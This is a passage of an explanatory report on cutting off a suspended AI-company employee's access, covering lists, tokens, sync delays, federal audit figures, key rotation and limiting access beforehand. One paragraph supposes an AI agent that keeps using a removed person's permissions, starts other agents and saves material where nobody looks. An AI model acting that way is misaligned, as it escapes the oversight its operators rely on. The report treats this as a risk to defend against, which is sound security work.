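Someone has to remove the person from the lists even if every colleague knows about the restriction, because people forget and software keeps sending material to everyone on them. An employer can automate some account removals, but much of this work depends on people who know how the project shares its material.

| Route | How material can still reach the person | What someone has to do |
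|---|---|---|
| Mailing lists | One list can contain another, so the person's name may not appear where the owner looks | Expand each list to individual addresses, including private ones, and remove the person |
| Calendar invitations | A repeating invitation brings new agendas, attachments and joining links | Remove the person from the whole series and change the joining link |
| Chat channels | New messages arrive on the person's phone, and the history stays open | Remove the person from every channel, including small groups that colleagues set up themselves |
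| Shared documents | Anyone with the link may be able to open a file, and the system may email out comments | Remove the person by name and replace open links |
| Standing meetings | The person turns up out of habit, or a colleague tells them afterwards what they missed | Tell whoever chairs the meeting, and ask those who attend not to pass on what they hear |
| Forwarding | A colleague forwards or blind-copies a message, or an automatic rule does it | Tell likely senders and search for automatic rules |
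| Paper copies | An assistant leaves the weekly printout on the usual desks | Correct the circulation list and tell whoever hands out the copies |

The person's incoming mail is a good place to start. A month of Dana's messages would show the project list, the design review, and the colleagues who write to her directly. It wouldn't show conversations or chats on a private app, so her manager should also ask the project lead where else the team discusses its results. The manager and project lead should avoid asking Dana's colleagues questions that reveal more than the notice does.

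Blind copies are particularly hard to find because other recipients can't see who was blind-copied, so they can't point out the mistake. An administrator can find the messages in the mail server's delivery records, but only if they went to an address on the company's own system or left through it. If a company lets a restricted person keep an email account, it should check those records for mail about the restricted projects until the restriction ends.

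Removing someone from the lists without telling anyone is also risky. A helpful colleague who notices that Dana is no longer on the project list may assume this is a mistake and forward her everything she has missed. The notice should therefore go out at the same time as the removals. For Dana, both need to happen before Thursday's design review, and the person chairing it should know what to do if she shows up.

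## How a status change reaches computer systems and doors

A notice can stop Dana's colleagues from sending her material, but the access lists for servers and locked doors have to change too. Her status change usually passes through several offices and pieces of software before it reaches those lists, and it can stall at any of them.

### From the decision to the lock

For Dana, who lost her clearance at noon on a Tuesday, the full sequence would look like this:

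1. The agency's security office suspends her clearance.
2. An official enters the decision in the authoritative record, which is the one other offices treat as correct. For a clearance this is the government's clearance database, and for a job it is the employer's human resources system.
3. The agency notifies the company, and the company's security office notifies whoever runs its accounts and doors.
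4. An administrator updates the company's directory, a central record of every account and the groups it belongs to.
5. Each server, file store and door receives the change and starts to refuse her.
6. An administrator ends any sessions she already has open.
7. Someone checks that all of this worked.

An administrator who closes an account can easily overlook sessions that are already open. Many companies use single sign-on, where one login opens many systems. When Dana logs in at 11:00, the login server gives her browser a token, a signed digital pass with an expiry time. The file store may accept that token until it expires without checking the directory again. If tokens last eight hours and an administrator closes her account at 12:30, she can't log in again, but she can keep reading files until 7:00 that evening unless someone also cancels the token.

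Doors can lag for a similar reason. Some door controllers keep their own copy of the access list so that they still work when the network is down. Dana's badge will open such a door until the controller receives a new copy.

The final check matters because the records of the earlier steps can be wrong in either direction. An administrator may mark the job as done after closing only one of Dana's two accounts, or a badge still listed as active may already have been shredded. The simplest check is to test the badge and the accounts, then search the logs for any successful entry since the decision.

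### Scheduled updates, pushed events and fresh checks

In *scheduled synchronisation*, software copies changes from one system to the next at fixed times, such as every hour or every night. This takes few resources, and a later run can pick up a change that an earlier one missed. However, each change has to wait for the next run, and the waits add up when several systems update in turn. If the human resources system updates the directory every night, and the directory updates the file store every hour, a change can take up to 25 hours to reach the file store.

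A system can instead send a message as soon as something changes. The OpenID Foundation, an industry standards body, publishes the Shared Signals Framework, a common way for systems to send each other security events, even if different companies run the systems. The foundation's Continuous Access Evaluation Profile defines events that affect open sessions, such as when a session is cancelled or a user's credentials change. With these standards, Dana's login server could notify the file store at 12:30, which could then cut off her access within seconds instead of at 7:00.

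The file store's owner still has to sign up for the events and program a response to them. Events can also fail, for example because the file store lists Dana under a different account name, so a company that uses pushed events still needs regular synchronisation to catch these failures.

A system can also decide whether to allow access each time someone requests it. NIST SP 800-162, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a method called attribute-based access control, in which software compares facts about the person, the file and the circumstances with a written rule. For example, a rule might allow access to contract files only if the person has an active clearance, belongs to the project and is using a company computer. Once an official changes Dana's clearance status to "suspended", every system that applies the rule should refuse her next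 request, without anyone having to find her name on twenty separate lists.

This method works only if the facts it uses are current. If each system stores Dana's clearance status for an hour to save time, she can keep her access for up to an hour after her status changes. If nobody records that Tomas has finished his part of the project, the rule will keep letting him in. A fresh check also has no effect on a file that Dana downloaded on Monday.

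Fresh checks are central to what US agencies call zero trust. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, or TIGTA (2026), which audits the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), describes the principle as continual verification of each user, application and transaction. An AI company would probably benefit most from applying this to its model weights, because few systems hold them and refusing access too late could be disastrous. Hourly synchronisation is enough for doors to low-risk areas, such as the canteen.

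Whichever method it uses, a company must decide what happens when a system can't get current information. A system that *fails open* keeps letting people in, usually based on the last information it received. A system that *fails closed* refuses everyone until the connection returns. Suppose the link between the directory and the file store breaks at 12:15 on Dana's Tuesday. If the file store fails open, she keeps her access until someone repairs the link. If it fails closed, everyone on the project loses access, including Dana and possibly the engineer who could repair the link.

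One compromise is to accept the last known answer for a short time, perhaps 15 minutes, and then refuse access. The choice can also depend on the material, so that model weights fail closed and the staff handbook fails open. Doors need separate rules for entry and exit, because people must be able to get out in a fire even when the lock won't let anyone in.

A missing record can leave a person's access in place, just as a broken link can. A system that admits everyone except people marked "suspended" will let Dana in if someone forgets to mark her. A system that admits only people a manager has approved within the past month will refuse her once her last approval is more than a month old, even if nobody marks her as suspended.

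### Calculating the exposure window

The exposure window runs from the decision to end a person's access until the last route to the material closes. The delay on each route is the sum of the delays at its steps, and the window is the longest of these totals:

exposure window = the maximum, over all routes, of (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

Here d₁ to dₙ are the delays at the successive steps of one route. Suppose the agency had phoned about Dana at 5 p.m. on a Friday and she had four routes to the contract material.

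| Route | Delays after the decision | Total | When it closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badge for the secure room | A guard edits the door's list after 0.5 hours | 0.5 hours | Friday, 5:30 pm |
| Systems behind single sign-on | 1 hour to synchronise, then up to 8 hours for an open session | 9 hours | Saturday, 2:00 am |
| Test server with a hand-kept list | The list's owner reads the request on Monday | 64 hours | Monday, 9:00 am |
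| Data store with a shared key | The key works until the team replaces it | No fixed limit | When someone replaces the key |

The nine hours for single sign-on are a worst case, in which Dana logs in just before the synchronisation. The shared key is a password that several people and programs use, so closing Dana's account doesn't affect it. The exposure window for the key is 120 hours if the team replaces it the following Wednesday at 5:00, and stays open indefinitely if nobody does.

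If the company now buys software that pushes events to every system behind single sign-on, the delay on that route falls from nine hours to a few seconds, but the exposure window is still 120 hours. To shorten the window, the company has to replace the key sooner and then deal with the hand-kept list.

A single figure for all the material can also mislead, so a company should calculate a separate window for each kind, starting with the most valuable. If the weights are available only through single sign-on, their window is nine hours, regardless of what happens to the test server. That is still long enough to copy a two-terabyte model over a fast data-centre link many times, so the pushed events may be worth buying after all.

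People also sometimes miss a hand-kept list altogether. Suppose Dana's name is on 20 of these lists, and each list's owner has a 5% chance of forgetting to remove her. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all 20 owners remember is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one forgets is about 64%.

Reducing that 64% to 5% would require each owner to forget only about once in 390 removals, which is a lot to ask of a busy engineer. Moving the material onto five lists would reduce it to about 23%. Keeping all 20 lists and adding a second check that catches four out of five mistakes would reduce it to about 18%.

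The mistakes may not be independent. If all 20 owners rely on the same email and it never arrives, they will all fail together. The chance of at least one failure might then be much lower than 64%, but a failure could leave Dana with every route. The company should ask each owner to confirm the removal and follow up with anyone who doesn't reply.

### Routes that people forget

These calculations include only recorded access routes. The routes people omit are often not in the person's name.

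A service account belongs to a program. If Dana wrote the script that copies training results to a dashboard each night, she may know the password for the account the script uses. An administrator who closes every account in her name will leave that one working. HSToday, a homeland security news site, reported that auditors found inadequate management and monitoring of service accounts at US Citizenship and Immigration Services. Its report on the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) describes a similar weakness.

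Groups can contain other groups. If an administrator removes Dana from the group that can open the contract files but leaves her in the evaluation team, which is itself a member of that group, she can still open the files. The administrator needs to check everything she can open through her groups and the groups that contain them.

The main directory can't control some systems, especially those run by a contractor or another department. TIGTA's audit *The IRS Needs to Address Access Control Deficiencies* (2026) covers one such system, a cloud data platform that the IRS deployed in April 2022. According to FedScoop, the IRS's central tool for controlling administrators' accounts can't manage those on the platform, because the platform runs on a Treasury Department cloud with a separate directory. The platform's managers pointed this out in January 2024.

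Teams also set up their own shared sites. TIGTA (2026) reviewed more than 18,000 IRS sites on SharePoint, a Microsoft product for sharing files. Only 1% were reported to use the agency's central access system, and 47% had no reported method of access control, though some of these may have had one. An administrator who removes someone from the central system therefore can't assume that the person has lost access to these sites. Audit logs were missing for 52% of the sites, which would make it hard to find out later who had used them.

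Personal devices can have their own enrolment. MeriTalk reported that 23 of 52 people who left the IRS between February and July 2025 stayed enrolled in a programme that lets staff use their own devices for work. TIGTA raised the problem on 1 October and the agency removed all 23 the next day, so removing them was apparently easy. The IRS provided evidence that none of them had used its network after leaving.

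Jobs that are already running can outlast the account of the person who started them. If Dana started a three-week training run on Monday, closing her account might not stop it, and her company may not want to stop it because the computing time is expensive. But if the run sends its results to her phone, she can still get the material that way. The company should transfer the run to another researcher and change where the results go.

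AI agents, programs that use an AI model to carry out multi-step tasks, make access harder to remove. Suppose Dana has set up an agent to read the project's new results every morning and send her a summary. The agent uses her permissions, perhaps through a token that lasts longer than her session. If an administrator ends only Dana's session, the agent may keep sending her summaries. It may also have started other agents or saved material where nobody thinks to look. A company can limit the problem by giving each agent its own account, recording the person it acts for, and ending its access whenever that person loses theirs.

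### Time limits in federal standards

NIST SP 800-53, the main catalogue of security controls for US federal systems, has separate controls for people who leave, people who move to another position and people who become a risk. When someone's employment ends, control PS-4 requires the organisation to disable their access within a set time, cancel their credentials, hold an exit interview, recover its property, and keep access to the information the person controlled.

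When someone transfers, control PS-5 requires the organisation to review whether they still need their current access to systems and buildings, and to change it to fit the new job. *FEMA Should Improve Controls to Restrict Unauthorized Access* (2023), a report by the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General, found that FEMA did not promptly adjust access when people changed position. HSToday reported that the agency had no process for removing unneeded access after a transfer between offices, and that the auditors identified 2,797 people who had transferred this way. Tomas could easily keep his access in an organisation like that.

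Control AC-2, on account management, requires someone to notify the people who run accounts when a user leaves or moves, or when a user's need to know changes. An addition, AC-2(13), requires the organisation to disable a person's accounts within a set time after discovering that the person poses a significant risk. This is the closest match to Dana's situation, because PS-4 doesn't apply while she still works for the company.

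NIST lets each organisation set the number of hours in these controls. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, sets many of these values for the companies it approves and lists them beside NIST's text in its *Rev5 Control Guidance*. Under the current revision, companies must notify account managers of terminations and transfers within eight hours, according to *What Are the Impacts of FedRAMP® Rev. 5?*, a guide from Coalfire, a firm that assesses cloud providers. Tevora (2023), another assessor, describes the eight-hour limit for terminations as stricter than before and says many companies neglect to notify account managers at all. ATO Pathways' *FedRAMP Rev 5 High Baseline* includes AC-2(13) among the 410 controls for the most sensitive systems.

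The eight-hour limit applies only to the notice. The account manager then has a separate period to disable the account, and a session may stay open after that. A cloud provider could meet every limit and still leave a person with access for well over eight hours.

The Defense Department has filled in similar blanks in another NIST publication, SP 800-171, whose controls apply to contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. *DoD Specifies Implementation Requirements for NIST 800-171 Cyber Standard*, a 2025 briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says that the department published values for the third revision while still requiring contractors to follow the second. One of the new values, listed in CompliancePoint's *Organization-Defined Parameters for NIST 800-171 r3*, requires contractors to disable inactive accounts within 90 days.

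This rule helps with forgotten accounts but not with a suspended employee who keeps logging in, because that account never becomes inactive. The employer has to close it deliberately, and soon. In comments on a draft of the revision, a reviewer for the department's chief information officer wanted accounts disabled the same day (DoD CIO, 2023). The reviewer also wanted the duty to notify account managers to come before the duty to disable accounts, because managers can't act on a change they haven't heard about.

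### Homeland Security and notices from managers

Inspectors general have measured how well several agencies remove access, but almost all of their figures concern people who left. Agencies may do better or worse with suspensions. A suspension is sudden, while a resignation usually has a date that everyone knows in advance. But suspensions are also rarer and more alarming, so officials may handle them more carefully. Also, a card that stayed active was not necessarily used to enter a building.

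The largest set of figures comes from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), whose staff carry identity cards with a chip that can open doors and log them into networks. The cards can stay active for up to six years. The department requires officials to end a person's access immediately when they leave, and its operating plan sets a limit of 18 hours.

According to FEDagent's *DHS Lags on Deactivating Access for Former Employees, Contractors*, auditors examined the records of 137,375 cardholders who left between the 2018 and 2021 fiscal years. Officials revoked 51% of the cards within 18 hours and 22% late. They may never have revoked the other 27%, more than 36,000 cards.

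The Intercept's *Department of Homeland Security Can't Even Secure Its Buildings* reports that some officials revoked cards but deliberately left the date blank, because entering it made reports so large that the database slowed down. Some of the 27% were therefore probably revoked cards with incomplete records. The department disputed the auditors' numbers but admitted that thousands of cards had stayed active when they shouldn't have.

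DHS OIG's *DHS Did Not Always Promptly Revoke PIV Card Access* attributes the delays mainly to the lack of an adequate way to make managers promptly tell security officials when someone left. Its first recommendation was to require managers to give notice within a specific time. An 18-hour limit for revoking a card is of little use if the security office doesn't hear about the departure for a week.

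DHS also told the auditors that it had disabled the part of the cards that logs people into networks, which would leave only the doors at risk. But US Citizenship and Immigration Services, which is part of DHS, was also slow to remove network access. HSToday reports that in a statistical sample of 297 people who left the agency in the 2021 fiscal year, 98 still had network access more than 24 hours after leaving, and 48 of those had it for at least 22 days.

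FEMA, another part of the department, had a scheduled process for closing accounts, with backup controls. HSToday reports that FEMA failed to close 263 accounts promptly. Nobody had scheduled 214 of them for closure. The backup controls eventually disabled those 214, but only after their users had kept access past their last working day.

This was the fourth audit since 2007 to find DHS failing to deactivate former employees' cards. The department accepted all six recommendations and expected to carry them out by February 2024. The inspector general's undated online record lists all six as open, but it may predate that deadline.

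### The Energy Department and linked systems

The Energy Department's figures allow a rough comparison between offices that pass paperwork by hand and a laboratory with linked systems. DOE OIG's *Personnel Security Clearances and Badge Access Controls for Separated Employees* (2021) began with 10,129 people who left between October 2015 and May 2018, of whom 2,241 had clearances. The auditors checked 2,703 of the 10,129 in detail, at the department's headquarters and in Albuquerque, New Mexico, where Sandia National Laboratories is based.

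When a cleared person leaves, the department gives the person's office or contractor two working days to notify the security office, which then has two more to update the clearance database. The auditors tested this four-day limit on a sample of 235 people.

| Leavers | Card records not updated | Clearances not ended within 4 working days | Clearances not ended within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters, federal staff | 47% of 979 | 40% of 58 | 12% |
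| Headquarters, contractors | 46% of 1,018 | 45% of 47 | 36% |
| Albuquerque, federal staff | 21% of 179 | 26% of 65 | 2% |
| Sandia, contractors | 18% of 527 | 14% of 65 | 2% |

At headquarters, the human resources, badge and clearance databases weren't connected, and the department had no rule on who was accountable for a late removal. Security officers depended on written notices from other offices. They told the auditors they had processed 95% of the terminations under review within two working days of receiving the notice. The auditors couldn't verify this, but if it is right, most of the delay at headquarters came from the offices that should have sent the notices.

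Sandia had connected its access request system to its badge and human resources systems and had named people responsible for reporting changes. The auditors thought both helped, but their figures can't separate the effect of the software from that of clear responsibility. The federal staff in Albuquerque also did better than headquarters on every measure. Their written instructions said who had to do what, and such instructions cost much less than new software.

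The comparison has other weaknesses. The auditors chose the 235 clearances by judgement, so the percentages don't apply to the whole department. They also couldn't match 4,326 of the leavers to the national card database, partly because of inconsistent middle names and aliases. More than 1,000 of these people appeared in the clearance database. An automated link between two systems would have the same problem if it could match records only by name.

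Sandia's results also show that an outdated record is weak evidence that a card still works. People who had left Sandia had been issued 76 cards that the national database didn't list as destroyed, but the laboratory had destruction records for all of them. Headquarters had issued 222 such cards and couldn't show that it had destroyed 197 of them.

At least one of the headquarters cards was used. An official saw a former employee enter the building and go to his old workspace in a restricted area. Nobody had recovered his card or updated his record. After the official reported him, security staff contacted him and got the card back without further trouble. The audit includes no estimate of how often this happened without a witness.

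The department agreed to revise its rules and connect its databases, and planned to finish by October 2022.

### The tax service and its contractors

The IRS partly automates the removal of access. When an employee leaves, the Treasury's personnel system sends the change to the IRS's access system, which should then remove the person's network access. TIGTA's *Assessment of Processes to Grant Access to Sensitive Systems* (2024) found 279 people whom the access system listed as having left but who still had access to at least one sensitive system in July 2023. TIGTA could work out how long ago 276 of them had left, which ranged from six to 502 days.

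The IRS had removed network access for all 279. It argued that this was acceptable because nobody should be able to reach a sensitive system without first getting onto the network, but it acknowledged that removing network access reduces the risk without eliminating it. TIGTA also found 20 leavers who had lost access to the sensitive systems but kept their network access. None of these 299 people had both kinds of access, so having two separate barriers provided some protection when one failed.

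Processing a contractor's departure depended much more on people. The contractor's employer had one business day to notify an IRS official who managed the contract. That official then had to fill in a checklist, collect the contractor's identity card and any computer, and ask for the contractor's accounts to be closed. TIGTA's *Former Contractor Employees Retained Access to IRS Facilities, Systems, and Equipment* (2024) examined the 18,454 contractors listed as active in the personnel system in April 2023 and found that 1,821 of them, or 10%, no longer had a current contract.

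Far fewer people still had working access. By October 2023, 63 of the 1,821 had not returned their identity cards. Thirteen of those 63 also had active network access, 12 of them to systems with sensitive data, and two more people had network access but no card. TIGTA couldn't check 299 people because the IRS couldn't find their identification numbers. About 1% of the rest still had network access. That is much less alarming than 10%, but an organisation trying to protect model weights would worry about even one such person.

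The IRS began to clean up its records in September 2023. By January 2024, it had corrected 37 of the 72 that TIGTA sampled at random. Of the 13 people with both a card and network access, two still had network access in February. The IRS has since turned on automatic warnings to the responsible official 90, 60 and 30 days before a contract ends. It also planned to mark contractors as departed automatically 30 days after the end date, unless they were working on another contract. These changes should catch people like Tomas, whose work ends on schedule, though it might take a month. They wouldn't help with someone like Dana, whose contract is still running. *Former Contractor Employees Retained Access IRS Facilities Systems and Equipment*, TIGTA's online record of the audit, still lists as open a recommendation for regular checks on how officials carry out removals.

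TIGTA's review of sensitive systems found that, in July 2023, 19 contractors had access to the IRS network and to sensitive systems even though their most recent background investigations had unfavorable results. IRS rules required their access to be suspended or disabled immediately. The agency had sent a denial notice for each contractor to the official who managed the contract, but none of those officials had acted on it.

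The IRS disabled network access for eight of the contractors in November 2023, more than three months after TIGTA's July check. The other 11 had received favourable decisions by then. TIGTA did not test whether any of the 19 had taken data. The figures cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, because TIGTA started from a list of people with access, which may have left out contractors whose access officials had properly removed.

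In these 19 cases, the investigators had reached a decision and the notices had gone to the right people. The IRS agreed to train its officials and to study whether it could automate the removal, which would require connecting several of its systems to the Treasury's personnel system. It gave itself until January 2026, which TIGTA thought was too slow.

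## Copies, keys and knowledge that remain after access ends

By Wednesday morning, Dana's accounts no longer work, her badge no longer opens the secure room, and her colleagues have stopped sending her contract material. But she still has the training results on her phone, knows the shared key to the contract's data store, and remembers the March training method. A contractor's program is also still using an access token she created in January. The company has to deal with each of these separately, because ending someone's future access doesn't recover anything they already have.

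### Files on a device

The company should start by asking for the device. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include this in a structured exit procedure, in which the employer also recovers storage media, asks departing employees to confirm that they have returned or deleted any company data in personal accounts, and reminds them of their duty of confidentiality. A company that follows this procedure only when people leave would miss Dana, who still works there, so it also needs a shorter version for suspensions, covering only the restricted material.

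If the company can't get the device back quickly, it can erase it remotely. This works only if the company enrolled the device in its management software beforehand, and the files stay readable until the device next connects and receives the command. The company can instead destroy the encryption key that the device uses to read its storage, which leaves the files in place but unreadable without the key. If the company has kept a spare key, its investigators can still examine the device later. This is useful in a suspension because wiping Dana's phone would also erase any record of whether she opened the results, and that record might clear her.

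Neither measure affects copies stored elsewhere. The company's logs can show which files reached Dana's laptop, which gives the security team a list to ask her about, but they usually can't show what happened to the files afterwards. Her written confirmation that she has deleted everything depends on her honesty and memory. Even an honest researcher could easily miss something. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that sensitive material builds up in email attachments, chat logs, abandoned code and drafts of conference papers.

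### Expiring and marked copies

A company can also hand out copies that stop working by themselves. The file stays encrypted on the laptop, and the program that opens it must get a key from the company's server each time. The server can stop supplying the key on a fixed date, at the end of a project or when the person's status changes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend expiring copies partly because nobody then has to remember to clean up.

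If Dana's colleague had sent the training results this way, Dana could not have opened them on her phone on Tuesday afternoon. Expiry would not have helped if she had read them before the suspension. Expiry also inconveniences people who are still trusted, such as a researcher who wants to work on a plane without a connection.

A marked copy contains small differences that are unique to one person or team. If the copy turns up outside the company, the security team can check its records to see whose it was. The team can also plant a different deliberate error in each version, such as a slightly altered training recipe. Unlike expiry, a mark can still be useful years after the person has left.

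Marks don't prevent anyone from sharing material, although people who know about them may be more careful. A mark can show which copy leaked, but not who leaked it, since a thief could have taken the copy from Dana. Planted errors could also cause an honest researcher to waste a week of computing time on a wrong setting.

### Replacing passwords and encryption keys

The company can make a secret useless without recovering it from Dana. Once an administrator changes a server's password, the old one no longer works. The team should finish removing her from its lists and chat channels before it sends out the new password, or she will receive that too.

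Encryption keys take more work, because a new key has no effect on files already encrypted with the old one. Suppose a server holds the contract's design notes, encrypted with key A. On Monday, Dana opens them, and her laptop uses key A to make a readable copy. On Tuesday, the agency suspends her clearance and an administrator introduces key B. On Wednesday, a colleague adds a page and saves the notes with key B.

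| Copy of the notes | Key needed | Can Dana read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's readable copy on her laptop | None | Yes, until the company wipes or recovers the laptop |
| Monday's version on a backup server | A | Yes, if she kept key A and can get the file |
| Wednesday's version | B | No |

Key B protects the new page. It can't protect Monday's readable copy, which no longer depends on any key.

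The company can re-encrypt the backup with key B, either immediately or when someone next changes the file. Waiting for the next change is called *lazy revocation*. As *Anonymous and confidential file sharing over untrusted clouds* (2019) defines it, a removed user can't read data created after the removal, but can still read older data until someone next writes to the same file.

Waiting can let a person read files for the first time after her permission ends. If Dana could open 5,000 files and opened only 300, she might still read the other 4,700. The usual argument for waiting, which appears in *Analysis of Different Privacy Preserving Cloud Storage Frameworks* (2012), is that the person already had permission to read the old version, but she may never have read it. Some files also never change. A company rarely rewrites the weights of a finished model, so lazy revocation could leave the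 old key working on them indefinitely.

Re-encryption is a second barrier, because Dana would need both the old key and the encrypted file, and a well-run server will not give her the file. It matters most when an outside company stores the files or backups are poorly guarded.

A company can split each of its most sensitive keys into shares so that no one holds the whole key. It might create five shares and require any three to unlock the data. Dana's single share would then be useless without help from two colleagues.

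### The cost of re-encryption

*On the Practicality of Cryptographically Enforcing Dynamic Access Control Policies* (Garrison, Shull and colleagues, 2016) measures how much work it takes to remove someone's access to encrypted files. It considers an organisation that stores its files with a cloud provider it doesn't trust with their contents. Each file has its own key. Each role, such as "evaluation engineer", has a key that unlocks the file keys, and each member of the role has a personal key that unlocks the role key.

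To remove one member, an administrator creates a new role key and encrypts it separately for everyone who remains. The administrator then re-encrypts the existing file keys with the new role key, so that the remaining members can still read the files. Finally, each file gets a new key, which takes effect when someone next saves it. The number of encryptions is:

encryptions = m + Σ (vᵢ + rᵢ)

Here m is the number of members who remain, vᵢ is the number of key versions stored for file i, and rᵢ is the number of roles that share the file. If 40 members remain and the role can open 200 files, each with two key versions and three roles, removing Dana takes 40 + 200 × (2 + 3) = 1,040 encryptions.

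Garrison and colleagues ran 100 one-month simulations for each of six real sets of access records, which covered between 35 and 493 users. Removing one person from one role took hundreds or thousands of encryptions on average. These usually took more than two seconds to compute on a workstation of the time and, for some of the sets, often more than 20 seconds. The estimates exclude the time needed to send data and coordinate users.

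They also leave out re-encrypting the files, because the design re-encrypts a file only when it next changes. To re-encrypt immediately, someone would have to lock, download, re-encrypt and upload every affected file. In the university's records, each removal affected about ten files, and re-encrypting them immediately added less than 1% to the total number of file encryptions in the simulation. In two sets of firewall records, the increases were 12% and 63%.

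Garrison and colleagues concluded that such overhead was probably prohibitive in realistic settings, even where access rules change only occasionally. An AI company may reasonably disagree for its most valuable files. Twenty seconds of computing is a small burden for closing off a training method, and the company may run its own servers, which can deny access to a removed user.

Replacing keys on a schedule can reduce the work involved, because one round covers everyone removed since the last. *Revocation-Ready CP-ABE Key Management for Blockchain-Based IoT Data Sharing* (2026) reports a test with 200 protected items and about 30 removals in three minutes.

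| When the system replaces the keys | Rounds in three minutes | Computing time | Longest wait after a removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every removal | About 30 | 1,292 seconds | None |
| Every 10 seconds | 18 | 775 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Every 60 seconds | 3 | 129 seconds | 60 seconds |

Each round takes about 43 seconds of computing, so the total computing time depends almost entirely on the number of rounds. The schedule saves computing time here because removals are so frequent, as they might be in a large network of connected devices. A laboratory that removes two people a week and replaces the keys after each removal would need only two rounds, or about 86 seconds of computing. Running a round every minute instead would take about 120 hours of computing a week and still cut off access more slowly.

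Better designs can also reduce the work in each round of rekeying. The system in *The Design and Implementation of a Rekeying-aware Encrypted Deduplication Storage System* (2016) replaced keys in under three seconds, and re-encrypting immediately took only about 0.6 seconds longer than deferring re-encryption until the next change. It is fast because it re-encrypts only a small part of each file, called a stub. Qi and Zheng (2017) propose that the storage provider add a new layer of encryption to the file at each removal, so that nobody has to download it. The layers and their keys accumulate, so the design needs ways to limit them. It also relies on the provider to add each layer as instructed.

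### Credentials that a person issued or shared

The token Dana issued for the contractor's program is a different problem, because the contractor is still using it. Closing her account cancels the token in some systems but not in others. The contractor may have done nothing wrong and may need the program for a deadline. The company should therefore record who issued each credential. When it stops trusting someone, a person it still trusts can review each credential they issued and either cancel it or take responsibility for it.

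If nobody does this, an expiry date limits the damage. A 30-day token stops working within 30 days of Dana's suspension, and after 15 days on average if the suspension falls at a random point in the token's life. A 24-hour token stops after 12 hours on average. Shorter lifetimes mean more renewals, though, and a failed renewal at 2 a.m. could halt a training run. Each renewal must also check that somebody the company trusts still vouches for the token, because a program that can renew its own token without this check has permanent access in practice.

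Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend the same approach for administrators, who would receive special privileges for a specific task and lose them automatically after a set period. Encryption keys can expire too. *Dynamic Credentials and Ciphertext Delegation* describes earlier work in which a nightly update lets users decrypt newly encrypted data only if their access has not been revoked. Dana's key would not receive Tuesday night's update, so it could not decrypt Wednesday's files. It could still decrypt Monday's files if she obtained them, so stored data needs separate treatment.

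### What a person remembers

The company can't remove the March method from Dana's memory, but it can tell her clearly what she must keep secret and give her reasons to do so. In a debriefing, a security officer goes through the projects she worked on, names the protected techniques, reminds her of the nondisclosure agreement she signed, and tells her whom to ask before she publishes or discusses anything related.

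The debriefing needs to be specific. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that former employees may not recognise that something they know is proprietary. AI researchers are used to discussing technical ideas openly, and a skilled questioner can draw out details in what feels like an ordinary conference conversation. Dana wouldn't know from a general reminder to protect confidential information whether the March method counts. The officer should discuss only projects Dana already knows about, or the debriefing will itself reveal secrets.

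Her duty of secrecy can continue after she leaves, but it works mainly as a deterrent. The company can sue her only if it learns of a disclosure and can prove it, which is difficult when a competitor could have discovered the same technique independently. She will also take general research skills to her next job, and the line between those skills and the company's secrets is often unclear. These limits are a good reason to treat nondisclosure agreements as a supplement to technical controls, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do.

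Experts consulted for one report thought that even amateurs could exploit the knowledge of former employees. The report's example is a 2025 US indictment accusing a technology worker of uploading his employer's proprietary information and leaving to start a company. Court cases probably understate how much people pass on from memory, because a conversation, unlike a file upload, often leaves no record for prosecutors to find.

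Time helps somewhat, because many techniques lose value as the field advances. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods, where appropriate, for moves between the most sensitive compartments. A company could similarly give a departing researcher several months of paid leave before she starts a new job, if the law and her contract allow it.

### Model weights and training methods

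A company can cut off a person's access to model weights almost completely if the weights never leave guarded servers. RAND's earlier study on securing weights includes a rule that companies should store them only on servers, never on local devices such as laptops. If Dana's company followed this rule, there is no copy on her laptop to recover. An administrator can cancel her tokens and replace the keys. Re-encrypting a two-terabyte model at an assumed two gigabytes per second would take about 17 minutes. Dana can't memorise terabytes of numbers, so the main remaining risk is a copy the company has overlooked, such as an old backup.

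The same steps give a training method much less protection, because Dana may be able to write the code again if she understands why the method works.

### The argument for limiting access beforehand

Since a company can't recover knowledge, what a person learns before a suspension may matter more than how quickly the company responds to it. Suppose Dana reads five sensitive documents a day for 200 working days, then continues at the same rate for five more days after the company decides to end her access. She will have read 1,025 documents. Removing her access instantly would have kept her from reading 25 of them, or about 2%. If the company had limited her to the quarter of the documents that her work required, she would have read about 256, even with the same delay.

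This calculation assumes that all documents are equally valuable and that Dana collects them at a steady pace. The newest results may be worth the most, and someone who expects to lose access may collect far more than usual in the last few days. The calculation also doesn't apply to weights that stay on servers. Dana holds none of them when the company makes its decision, so they could only be lost in the time before access ends, which makes fast removal very important. The argument for limiting access beforehand is therefore strongest for research insights.

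Narrow access also makes removal easier. In the earlier example, removing Dana from a role that could open 200 files took 1,040 encryptions. With 50 files, it would take 290.

The main objection to narrow access is that it slows research. A researcher may solve a problem by combining ideas from two projects, which she can't do if she can see only one of them. Two teams may unknowingly do the same work, and a reviewer who sees only part of a system may miss a mistake. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that their strictest rule, which bars anyone from working in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, is particularly difficult for AI research.

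The report's experts generally agreed that security was needed and that strong security would be costly, but they disagreed about whether the benefits of such measures justified the costs for a particular organisation. These are expert judgements, and the report includes no measurement of how much narrow access slows a laboratory down.

Some restrictions are less of a burden than others. A company can let Dana use a technique without showing her how it works, for example by giving her a tool that cleans raw data. It can give her two weeks of access to a second project when she has a specific question. It can also reserve the tightest limits for the few insights that would be most damaging to lose and are likely to stay valuable for years.

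A few people, such as the research lead who decides which methods to combine, still need to know nearly everything. Limiting their access would prevent them from doing their jobs, so the company has to choose them carefully and notice early if something goes wrong.

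## When a warning sign should change a person's access

An insider-risk programme is how an organisation notices, assesses and responds to signs that someone it trusts may cause harm. *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) defines an insider as "a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways". The harm need not be deliberate, so the term covers a researcher who is tricked into sending a training method to a stranger as well as one who sells it.

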